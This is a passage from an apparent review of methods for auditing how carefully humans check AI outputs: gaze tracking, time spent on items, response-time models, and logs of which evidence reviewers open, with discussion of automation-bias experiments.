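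Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones (*d* = 0.20, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). First fixations were also slightly longer on rejected responses (*d* = 0.18). However, the preferred and rejected labels came from the original dataset, not from these readers, so a reader may have preferred a response labeled "rejected".

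Preferred responses were also much longer and used slightly longer words. Longer words should have increased the time per word, so they cannot explain the result, but response length might. If people read the later parts of long responses more lightly, as they did in PreferRead, their average time per word would fall.

A comparison in the same study suggests that the texts themselves explain part of the result. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a language model to predict reading times from each response, without information about a reader or a choice. The predicted first fixations were also longer on rejected responses, by about as much as the real ones (*d* = 0.22). Predicted total reading times differed too, though by less than the real ones (0.12 against 0.20). At least for first fixations, the texts may explain the whole difference, with no effect of the reader's judgement.

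In an audit, the study's method of correcting tracker errors would make people who skim diagonally down the page look more thorough than they were. If a fixation appeared to the right of the previous one but on a different line, the software treated the change of line as an error and moved the fixation back to the previous line. This makes sense for someone reading line by line, but a diagonal skimmer's eyes also move right and down.

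The dataset can also be used to estimate roughly how many trials an audit would need. Total reading time on fixated words averaged 0.53 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.39 across responses. If one labeller's times varied that much, ten responses would estimate their average to within about 0.24 seconds at 95% confidence, which is too imprecise to distinguish an unusually fast reader from a typical one. A hundred responses would narrow the margin to about 0.08 seconds.

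Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, studied people in more ordinary conditions. In their study, 59 crowd workers chose topics from Wikipedia and asked chatbots 1,336 questions about them. For about half the questions, the workers saw two responses side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse position and a webcam estimate of gaze about ten times a second, without hiding any text.

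The researchers then tried to predict each worker's choice between the two responses. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a model that also used mouse and gaze data. That model's accuracy fell to 62.7% without gaze data and 60.9% without mouse data. Mouse data helped most with long responses, because people had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll.

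The figure of 64.2% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the pairs they later tested on, which let information about the right answers leak into the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Even with it, adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and each accuracy figure had a standard error of about one point. When the researchers used the predicted preferences to train language models, a judging model rated the results higher if the predictions had not used gaze. They suspect that noise in the gaze data caused this, which is plausible because a webcam provides little information about gaze on passages smaller than half a screen.

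Workers in Chang and colleagues' study tended to spend more time on the response they preferred and to read further into it. In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses, whereas Chang and colleagues relied largely on total time and on how far people read. Both findings can be true, because someone who abandons a bad response after struggling with its opening will spend more time per word on it and less time in total.

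*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and Bai, 2026) found a similar link for images. Thirty people made 1,800 choices between pairs of AI-generated images. About a second before they decided, their gaze shifted towards the image they would choose. Gaze data predicted the choice with 68% accuracy and separated confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy. People switched between the images more often when they were unsure.

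None of these studies tested whether people who looked longer, or further into a response, judged more carefully. A labeller who always reads the opening lines and then picks the more confident response could have a perfectly predictable gaze. Chang and colleagues found a group of recordings in which people "barely read the response at all", but they didn't report whether the labels from those recordings were worse. They had already removed 24 of their 83 workers after checking for too little gaze on the responses and for weak summaries of the conversations. Those workers, like the low-coverage trials excluded from PreferRead, are the ones most worth examining in an audit.

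### Gaze and correct judgement

*Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024) tracked the gaze of people with some background in medical imaging or image processing as they judged how well software had aligned a three-dimensional scan with an X-ray. Surgeons rely on such alignments to see where they are working, but nobody knows the true error during an operation. The researchers simulated the alignments, so they knew the true error and could compare it with each participant's estimate and gaze.

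They divided each image into square patches and gave more weight to patches where the X-ray and the aligned scan disagreed. They multiplied each patch's fixation count by its weight and added up the results, and did the same for fixation time. People who scored higher on either measure made smaller errors (*p* = 0.016 for the count and 0.022 for the time). Two measures of how widely or unpredictably the gaze moved had no significant relationship with error.

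This is closer to evidence of scrutiny than anything in the preference studies, but it is weak. Cho and colleagues recruited 22 people and excluded 12 because tracking failed, often due to movement or glasses. They tested four measures, and a standard correction for four tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, which neither result meets. Both weighted totals also rise when someone looks at the whole image for longer, so they don't show whether someone checked the right places or just checked slowly.

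The display may have influenced both gaze and accuracy. Participants saw the images with a plain outline, with circles around possible mismatches, or with arrows suggesting better matches. The display significantly changed how often and how long they fixated. The published analysis accounted for differences between participants but describes no adjustment for the display when relating gaze to error. If the circles or arrows drew participants' eyes and also made the errors easier to judge, longer looking would accompany higher accuracy even if it did not cause it.

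Training overseers to look in the right way would not necessarily reduce their mistakes. Hooge and colleagues describe work by Kok and colleagues on radiology, where textbooks recommend inspecting an image in a fixed order. Experts did inspect images more systematically than novices, but novices trained to do the same did not benefit. The experts may have moved their eyes as they did because of what they knew.

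Hooge and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Toffolo and colleagues in which people with strong or weak obsessive-compulsive tendencies searched a display for a target. Both groups searched for about as long when the target was present, but the group with strong tendencies searched longer and made more fixations when it was absent. This suggests that differences in thoroughness are easiest to see when there is nothing to find. Careful and careless reviewers may likewise both stop searching once they find a fault that is easy to recognise. An auditor should therefore also compare how reviewers read outputs with no fault in them, because each reviewer then has to decide when they have checked enough.

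For text, the evidence that gaze can identify correct judgements is even weaker. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 54 people as they checked factual claims. Most of their models were about 79% accurate at predicting from gaze whether a decision was correct. But participants were right in about 79% of trials, so always predicting a correct decision would have been equally accurate.

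## Time spent on an item

Most labelling platforms already record when a person opens an item and when they submit a verdict. The difference between these times is the time spent on the item. Measuring it costs almost nothing and doesn't change the display, because it requires no camera or blurred text. But researchers cannot tell from this single number which parts of the output the person spent time on, or whether they spent it on the output at all.

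### What a timestamp includes

Elapsed time combines reading, thinking, checking, typing and time away from the task. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators compared pairs of model responses in seven languages, taking an average of 12 minutes per example. They judged each pair on several criteria and wrote a rationale for each judgement, so they may have spent a good part of that time writing.

In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur broke the total time down by using a script to log workers' browser activity on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The script recorded clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, mouse movements and changes of focus (switching to another window or back). It also added a "delay" event for every 200 milliseconds without activity. From these logs, they could calculate how long the page was in focus, and how long a worker waited before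 typing and paused between keys.

Workers took 73 seconds to tick the nouns in a list, and the times Mechanical Turk recorded differed from the logged time on task by an average of 21 seconds. The difference was 37 seconds in a reading test that took about six minutes. Much of the difference in the noun task came from a few workers who accepted a task and left it open for a long time before starting.

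The logs predicted the quality of the work with varying accuracy. In the noun task, a model using clicks, boxes ticked and the gap between the two clocks correctly predicted whether a submission met the researchers' standard 83.2% of the time. Predicting that every submission met it would have been right 62.7% of the time, since 116 of the 185 did. In an image-tagging task, time and the variety of keys pressed identified cheating with 93.0% accuracy, compared with about 85% for assuming that no one cheated.

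The reading test is the closest of these tasks to overseeing AI outputs, and the predictions for it were weak. Workers read a passage and answered nine questions. Their predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.26, so the predictions accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) later applied the same approach to relevance judgements, using logs to predict whether a label was correct and how accurate a worker was.

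Focus time suits tasks that people can finish without leaving the page. To check a model's claim, an overseer may have to open a search engine or run some code, and that time would be logged as out of focus. If an auditor subtracted it, an overseer who checked the claim would look hastier than one who didn't. When the page is in focus but the mouse is still, the log doesn't show whether the overseer is thinking or looking at a phone.

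### Verdicts faster than anyone can read

Very short times are easier to interpret. Someone who reads at most *r* words a minute and gives a verdict on an *n*-word text after *t* seconds can have read at most *rt*/(60*n*) of it. If that fraction is below 1, they did not read all of it.

The average item in de Langis and colleagues' preference dataset had 356 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 238 words a minute, reading an item of average length once takes about 90 seconds.

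A floor of 90 seconds would wrongly flag many people who read the whole item, because 238 words a minute is only an average. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to the Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, so one reading of the item would take them between 71 and 122 seconds. The same article gives about 800 words a minute as the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension. Readers reached it in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another in the same place, so their eyes did not have to move. At that speed the item takes 27 seconds, and probably no one could read all of it faster on an ordinary screen.

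A labeller who gives a verdict after 20 seconds has therefore left at least a quarter of the item unread, and more than three quarters if they read at an average speed. In 45 seconds, a very fast reader could finish the item, but an average reader would get through only half. An auditor who sees a time between 27 and about 70 seconds has grounds to suspect that the labeller skipped part of the item, but no proof.

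The argument holds only if the words are new to the labeller and the clock starts when the text appears. An auditor should therefore leave out any prompt that the labeller has already seen in an earlier comparison. Some records contain only submission times, so a labeller who reads five items in separate tabs and then submits them all in a row will seem to have judged four of them in a few seconds each.

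When a labeller submits too quickly to have read everything, the skipped reading may be harmless if the choice was easy. A long time doesn't show that the labeller read carefully, since someone who submits after five minutes may have read every line twice or taken a break.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes overall, but the fastest annotator's median was 108 seconds. Reading both stories in that time would require 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. That speed is in the grey zone, nearly twice Brysbaert's average for fiction but well below 800 words a minute.

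The researchers kept this annotator's data because the annotator had extensive training in rapid literary reading, and because excluding this person's ratings changed the results about as much as excluding those of some much slower colleagues. The training makes fast reading plausible but doesn't show that it happened. The similar effect on the results is weak evidence of reading, because someone who rates stories on a first impression can easily produce ratings that look like everyone else's. It would have been more useful to count the pairs that took under 68 seconds, the time needed to read 900 words at 800 words a minute.

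People also get faster with practice. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured the gaps between submissions as three annotators labelled tweets. The median gap fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Agreement held steady during the largest speed-up and dropped most sharply after the annotators' speed had levelled off. Around then, they also began giving the same label many times in a row, so repeated labels may be a better warning sign than speed.

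### Response-time effort

When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some of them answer questions too quickly to have considered them, which researchers in educational testing call rapid guessing. Wise and Kong introduced a score for this in 2005 called response-time effort, the share of items on which a person took at least as long as the item's time threshold. A labeller who falls below the threshold on 12 of 200 items scores 188/200, or 0.94.

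The result depends on how researchers set the thresholds. The simplest method uses the same threshold for every item, even though some items need longer than others. Another sets each threshold at a fraction of the item's average time, often 10%. A third uses the distribution of times on each item. If some people guess and others work on the answer, their times should form two humps, and researchers put the threshold in the dip between them.

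These thresholds can be much more lenient than a reading floor. If labellers took two minutes on average over the 356-word item, the 10% rule would give a threshold of 12 seconds. Even at 800 words a minute, a labeller could read only 160 words in that time.

Researchers can check a time threshold on a multiple-choice test, because answers faster than the threshold should be right about as often as chance, or a quarter of the time with four options. They can also test whether using the threshold improves scoring. In *An Application of Item Response Time*, Wise and DeMars (2006) built a scoring model that accounts for rapid guesses and compared it with a standard model on real and simulated data containing such guesses. Their model fitted the data better, and its proficiency estimates had higher convergent validity. These results support the index in aggregate but do not show that any particular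 fast answer was a guess.

Preference labels have no answer key, so an auditor would need a substitute for the first check. The auditor could compare each person's labels with those of careful labellers. If the platform randomizes the order of the two responses, people who click without reading should agree with careful labellers half the time. This comparison would miss labellers who just pick the longer response.

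Response-time effort has a more basic limit when people judge long texts. On a short test question, a guess usually takes much less time than a real attempt, so a threshold can be set in the dip between the two groups of response times. A labeller can read any fraction of a long response, so there may be no such dip. Someone who reads half of every response could score 1.0, the maximum. Labellers who know the threshold can also wait until it has passed before answering.

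When fast answers occur can also help explain them. In high-stakes exams, people typically guess rapidly when they run out of time, while in low-stakes tests rapid guesses are scattered throughout. If a labeller's fast verdicts all come just before a deadline, workload may be a more likely cause than attitude.

### Why a long time is ambiguous

The drift-diffusion model is the standard psychological account of how long choices take. It treats a choice between two options as a running tally that starts at zero. Evidence for one option raises the tally, evidence for the other lowers it, and random noise moves it either way. The person decides when the tally reaches an upper or lower boundary.

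The outcome depends on the drift and the boundary. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the tally moves, and reflects how much better one option seems to the person. The boundary, *a*, is how far the tally must move before the person decides, and reflects how much evidence they want. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) give the standard results for a simple version of the model in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. The chance of choosing the option that the drift favours is 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*)), and the average decision time is *a* tanh(*av*)/*v*, or *a*² when the drift is zero. The table applies the formula for decision time to a hasty labeller and a cautious one, in the model's arbitrary units of time.

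| How the options compare | Hasty labeller (*a* = 1) | Cautious labeller (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No difference (*v* = 0) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Moderate preference (*v* = 1) | 0.76 | 1.93 |
| Strong preference (*v* = 2) | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Both labellers take longer when the options are closer. The cautious labeller takes longer than the hasty one on every pair but, with a moderate preference, is more likely to choose the favoured option (98% versus 88%). A cautious labeller with a strong preference takes as long, on average, as a hasty one who sees no difference, so a single response time isn't enough to distinguish them.

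A low drift can mean that two outputs are equally good, as two poems might be, or that the labeller can't tell which is better, as when one of two legal answers is badly wrong but the labeller doesn't know enough law to see it. De Langis and colleagues found that labellers who disagreed had read more slowly, which fits either explanation.

Care corresponds most closely to the boundary, so an auditor would want to estimate each labeller's boundary from many choices, preferably on items that other labellers also judged. That would be difficult for text. The model describes only the time spent deciding, and researchers add a separate "non-decision time" for taking in the options. Sawarni and colleagues note that this is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. For a 356-word item, non-decision time could be a minute and a half, much longer than the decision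 itself. People also form opinions as they read, so reading and deciding overlap.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Developers of reward models use response times differently, to estimate how strongly an annotator prefers one output over another. If people take longer to choose between options of similar quality, then a fast choice suggests a strong preference, which a plain label does not record. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models. Because some people are faster than others and long texts take longer, it compares times only within groups of choices by the same annotator on texts of similar length. Within each group, the model learns to predict a larger difference in quality for faster choices.

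They tested it on MultiPref, a real dataset of 10,461 response pairs with four annotations each. For comparison, they trained other models with different signals of strength, including a random one, and scored all of them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Signal of preference strength | Average score over 30 training runs |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
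| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than random order, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. On held-out pairs from MultiPref, the response-time model did beat the choices-only model, by 72.4% to 70.9%, but the random-order model scored 72.2%, so the response times contributed little or nothing.

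Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation procedure obscured the signal. MultiPref records the total time spent on each annotation, which included stating how strong the preference was, judging separate qualities such as truthfulness, and justifying the choices. Annotators with a strong preference may have had more to write about it and so taken longer, whereas the theory predicts a short time. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

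Agreement was the best signal, but the comparison favored it. Each model trained on only one of the four annotations per pair, while the agreement score also drew on the other three. A developer would have to pay for four labels per pair to measure agreement, but could record response time with a single label at no extra cost.

Response times have helped in other studies, mostly where the times were simulated. In Kaufmann and colleagues' own simulations, their method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a choices-only model. Sawarni and colleagues found that response times reduced errors in learning preferences between images. The images were real, but a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, so the experiment shows how response times could help if people behaved as that model assumes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically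 that response times can let a reward model adapt to new people from a few examples in cases where choices alone are not enough.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) used real response times to estimate the average preference of a varied group of anonymous people. Suppose that 60 people slightly prefer one response and 40 strongly prefer the other. Counting choices would tend to favour the first response even if the average preference favours the second. But the 40 should decide faster, and their speed indicates how strongly they feel. The paper tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Using response times brought the estimate closer to the group's true average. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994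 for choices alone.

That gain is small, and the task suits the method unusually well. Each choice involved only two sums and a delay, which are quick to read, and nobody had to explain their answer, so most of the recorded time probably went on deciding. A labeller comparing two long responses spends most of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues recommend recording response times for language-model preferences, but they have not shown that it would help with such comparisons.

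Their method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. An audit of scrutiny has to measure that variation, so their method cannot help with one, however well it recovers preferences.

The two uses of response time can conflict. An auditor would take a five-second verdict on a 356-word item as a sign that the labeller did not read it. ResponseRank would treat the same verdict as one of that labeller's strongest preferences, because it was among the fastest. A developer who trains on response times should therefore first remove verdicts below the reading floor, or the reward model will learn most from labels given after little or no reading.

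## Records of which evidence the overseer checked

Verification sampling is the share of the necessary evidence that an overseer opens before deciding on an output. To measure it, an auditor can list the evidence a person would need to confirm or refute the output, then log which items the overseer opens. Unlike reading time, this measure shows whether the overseer compared the output with anything outside it, since an overseer can spend five minutes on an answer without opening any of the sources it cites.

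### Computing the share

Verification sampling is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of items of evidence needed to check an output and *k* is the number of those items the overseer opens between seeing the output and giving a verdict. An item can be a source, a sensor reading, a test to run or a calculation to redo. Opening the same item twice, or opening something that isn't one of the *n* items, doesn't raise the score.

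An item of evidence is necessary if a person could not tell without it whether the output is right. Other items are relevant but not needed to settle that question. Suppose a model answers a pharmacist's question about a new drug and makes four claims. Before approving the answer, a reviewer opens the trial report, the regulator's notice and a press release that repeats the size of the trial.

| Claim in the answer | Necessary evidence | Opened? |
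|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients | The trial report | Yes |
| The regulator approved the drug in March 2024 | The regulator's notice | Yes |
| The drug is safe to take with warfarin | The drug's label | No |
| A year's treatment costs €876 | The price list, to redo the calculation | No |

The reviewer checked three sources for the four claims, but the press release was not necessary, so the verification sampling score is 2/4, or 50%. If the auditor counted all five relevant items, the score would be 3/5, or 60%. The score treats all four claims as equally important. If the auditor gave the warfarin claim a weight of 7, because an error there could kill someone, and each of the others a weight of 1, the score would fall to 2/10, or 20%.

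Checking only some of an output's claims limits how often those checks can catch an error. If exactly one of four claims is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, a reviewer who checks the sources for two of them can catch the error through those checks at most half the time. The reviewer might also recognize an error in an unchecked claim from prior knowledge, or open the right source and still miss the error.

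The ceiling can be lower when a conclusion depends on several facts together. For example, two mechanical faults might produce the same first three readings and differ only in the fourth. An overseer who opens only the first three has opened 75% of the evidence but still can't tell the faults apart. For such outputs, an auditor should also report how often the overseer opened all the necessary evidence.

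Rejected outputs should be scored differently, because refuting an answer usually takes less evidence than confirming it. A reviewer who opens the drug's label first, finds a warning about warfarin and rejects the answer has checked enough, but scores only 25%. For rejections, it makes more sense to record whether the reviewer opened at least one item that refutes the output.

### Who decides what is necessary

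The main evidence on this measure comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch logged how people checked an automated aid's diagnoses of faults in a simulated machine. They used a task analysis to work out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, and scored necessary and relevant readings separately. They could list these readings exactly because every fault in the simulation had known symptoms.

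AI outputs rarely come with a list of the evidence a reviewer needs to check, so someone has to write one, preferably a subject expert who hasn't seen the verdicts. An expert who already knows which claim is false may overstate how obvious it was that the reviewer needed to check it. The list should name facts rather than documents. A reviewer could confirm the size of a trial from a public registry instead of the trial report, and this would be scored as no check if only the report counted.

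Writing the list takes about as much work as reviewing the output properly, which limits the method to a sample of outputs. Some reviewers also don't need all of the evidence, since a pharmacist who knows that the drug interacts with warfarin can reject the answer without opening any of it. Low scores are therefore more worrying when the reviewer approved the output and had no special knowledge of the subject.

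### The first experiment

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When an alarm signaled a fault, the student had to identify it and order a repair. Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis. One version of the aid gave only the diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and a third carried out the actions once the student agreed.

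The system hid its readings, as on an information board. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or history graph revealed it for ten seconds. Verifying a diagnosis took two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for moderately complex ones. For the most complex faults, students had to open two readings and adjust the system twice to tell two possible diagnoses apart. The researchers warned students who had the diagnostic aid that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. Students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

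The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks. The students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share didn't decline. As time went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were relevant but unnecessary, probably because they had learned which readings mattered. An auditor who counted every click would have interpreted this drop as growing carelessness.

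The share fell slightly as checking took more work, from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 93.1% for medium ones and 91.1% for the most complex. On the most complex faults, students whose aid carried out the repairs completed the fewest steps. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments.

Then the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students (42.9%) accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so trained people could work it out from the readings. Accepting a wrong recommendation from an automated system is called a commission error. Psychologists attribute such errors to automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own thinking and search for information.

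Verification sampling did not predict which students would accept the wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the students who caught the fault had not opened a significantly larger share of the necessary readings. Speed did not indicate which version of the aid was riskiest either. Students whose aid carried out the repairs took an average of 20.9 seconds to order one, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups. Yet 5 of those 14 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 and 7 in the other groups.

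### Slowing down at a contradiction

The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading they opened, but only when the readings contradicted the aid. Students who caught the aid's mistake slowed down sharply at that point, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. While the aid was right, both groups had spent about the same time per reading.

This suggests that slowing at a contradiction is a sign of scrutiny, but the students may have spent the extra time after noticing the problem. A student who rejected the aid's diagnosis had to take time to find another before ordering a repair. The slowing is therefore better evidence that a student took in the contradiction than that they had been reading more carefully beforehand. A student who noticed the contradiction and immediately dismissed it might not slow down at all.

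An auditor could not have identified the students who would miss the fault from how fast they worked while the output was correct. Their speed is a sign only when the evidence contradicts the output, so the auditor needs outputs with a known fault as well as a record of the overseer's usual pace. With AI outputs, the auditor could compare how long a reviewer keeps open a source that contradicts the answer and supporting sources of similar length. The 2012 experiments did not test this with prose, where differences in difficulty could easily hide the effect.

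### Three routes to a commission error

The 11 students who opened everything and still followed the aid might have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or they might not have taken in what they opened. Both cases look the same in a log. The second experiment, reported two years earlier in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), added a questionnaire to tell them apart.

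This time 88 engineering students used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The final diagnosis was always wrong, and the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. They classified the 11 students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis by comparing their answers with the log.

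| Route to the error | What the log shows | What the student reports | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | At least one necessary reading left unopened | Not needed to classify the case | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | All necessary readings opened | Wrong or missing account of what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting | All necessary readings opened | The contradiction, correctly described | 1 |

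Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower than that. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, despite opening both. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students looked at the readings without taking them in, as a radiologist can look straight at an object on a scan and miss it. The student who knew about the contradiction gave no clear reason for following the aid.

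The questionnaire doesn't fully separate failing to notice from forgetting. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three students may have misread the number, or forgotten it and filled in what they expected. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, but the 77 had just based a decision on an abnormal reading, which would make it easier to remember. The method is also hard to repeat, because people who expect questions about what they opened will start memorising it.

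These subgroups are too small to show how common each route is. Four of 11 is 36%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%, and the evidence for discounting comes from a single student. The mix also differs between studies. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 errors followed a complete check, whereas in earlier studies with a similar task, which Manzey and colleagues review, most people who made the error had not checked properly. Complete verification sampling still doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, since 16 of the 29 commission errors in the two experiments followed a complete check.

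### The effect of an earlier failure

Half of the 88 students also saw the aid fail at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Manzey and colleagues used a chi-squared test and reported the difference as significant (*p* < 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a *p*-value of about 0.049, so the result is borderline.

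An early failure also led to more checking. In the longer sessions, with 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their self-rated trust in the aid gradually recovered while it worked correctly, but they kept checking just as much. An auditor therefore can't reliably infer how much people check an AI system from how much they say they trust it.

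Manzey and colleagues infer that the extra checking lowered the risk of error. But they compared checking only in the longer sessions, where an early failure made almost no difference to errors (2 of 22 students against 3 of 22). Most of the overall difference in errors came from shorter sessions with five correct diagnoses, where none of the 22 students who had seen a failure made the error, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. A recent failure may have reduced errors for a while by making students more attentive to what they opened, without changing how much they opened, but the groups are too small to tell.

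### Checking a hiring dashboard

*Check the box!* (2023) studied a task closer to ordinary office work. Its 93 participants, most of them psychology students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten job applicants, first for one position and then for another. The researchers presented the dashboard's ratings as the work of an AI system and built three errors into each task. Two applicants had high ratings despite lacking an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the dashboard had failed to recognise a degree.

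The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords. Participants had to click through to an applicant's profile to discover an error, and could click further to detailed charts or to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The software recorded the time spent, clicks made and pages visited at each level. The study calls these raw totals "verification intensity". They don't measure what share of the necessary evidence a participant checked.

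Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, especially if they checked the profiles and detailed charts. Correlations between verification intensity and the number of suitable applicants chosen ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 at the levels with that evidence, and from 0.12 to 0.23 for the chatbot transcripts, where most were not significant. This supports separating necessary evidence from merely relevant evidence. But even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and more capable or motivated participants may have both checked more and judged better.

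The experiment also tested whether getting people to check more would improve their decisions. Some participants received a warning that the system could make errors. In the first task, they visited an average of 15.2 pages of detailed charts, compared with 8.3 for people without the warning. But their choices of applicants were not significantly better in either task. They averaged 4.39 out of 5 in both, while the comparison group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly. Reminding other participants of their legal responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on checking or accuracy.

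The task may have been too easy for extra checking to help, since every group averaged more than four out of five. But the result is also a reason not to make verification intensity a target. A company that told its reviewers to open more pages could get more clicks and more confident reviewers without catching more errors.

### Detecting too little and too much checking from gaze

When the evidence is already on the screen, an overseer can check it without clicking on anything, so a log won't record the check. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, used eye tracking to measure checking in a time-critical monitoring task in which an AI system suggested alarms, as it might for someone watching for drones. People doing such a task have to balance checking the suggestions against responding quickly. They over-rely on the AI if they accept suggestions with too little checking, and under-rely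 on it if they trust them too little, for instance by spending time on unnecessary checks.

Wu and colleagues found that gaze patterns related to verification distinguished over- and under-reliance from appropriate reliance. They built a model from these patterns, and in a second study it reliably detected both problems while people were still working. A system could use the model to prompt someone who had stopped checking.

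This goes beyond verification sampling, which can only reward more checking. For an emergency alarm, a score of 100% may mean that the person responded too late. Preference labelling and red-team review are seldom so urgent, and missing a fault usually matters more than losing a minute. The method also suits monitoring displays better than long answers. An alarm and the object that triggered it appear in separate places on a screen, but two contradictory sentences may be only a line apart, too close for a webcam to show which one the person is reading.

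### Sources, code and calculations

When an AI answer has citations, the obvious thing to log is which sources the person opened. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and judge how accurate the answers were. The researchers didn't mention the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 on a 5-point scale.

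These rates show that students seldom opened sources, but they probably overstate how careless the students were. Each rate is a share of all references, and several references often support the same claim. In a separate analysis, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If two were enough to verify an answer, a student who opened both would have clicked on only 21% of the references. Hovering over a reference can also bring up a preview with enough text to settle a simple point. Students might also have been able to judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour, without help.

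Overseers also check answers against evidence that the system didn't cite. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record every page that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Some people always checked its answers and others never did, and the choice depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer. If the same is true at work, an auditor might need to log only a few outputs to identify overseers who never check, far fewer than it takes to estimate reading speed.

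Consulting another AI system predicted more accurate answers in this study, but searching the web did not. People may have searched most when they were least sure, which would hide any benefit, or they may have visited pages without finding the fact they needed. A count of pages can't distinguish between these explanations, but a list of necessary facts would at least show whether the person reached a page containing the answer. The result for AI systems makes such a list harder to write, because people who consulted a second chatbot did better even though a chatbot isn't evidence in the way a trial report is and may repeat the first one's mistake.

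*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who verified sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system's answer, but still accepted some wrong answers. Similarly, students in the spacecraft experiments could open every necessary reading and still follow the aid.

For code, the list of necessary evidence usually consists of tests. A log of commands shows whether the reviewer ran the program, but running it once on an easy input proves little, as does running tests the model wrote if they contain the same mistake as the code. The list should therefore specify a test that would fail if the code were wrong. Calculations are harder to log because a reviewer may redo a sum mentally instead of in a spreadsheet, so a missing record is weak evidence that the reviewer skipped an easy sum.

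The effort needed to open the evidence also affects the score. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, notes that explanations and citations can leave people with a lot of source material to review. Warren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people engage more with evidence that opens inside the answer than with links to other sites. If one labelling platform uses links and another uses drop-down excerpts, their overseers may get different scores even if they are equally careful.

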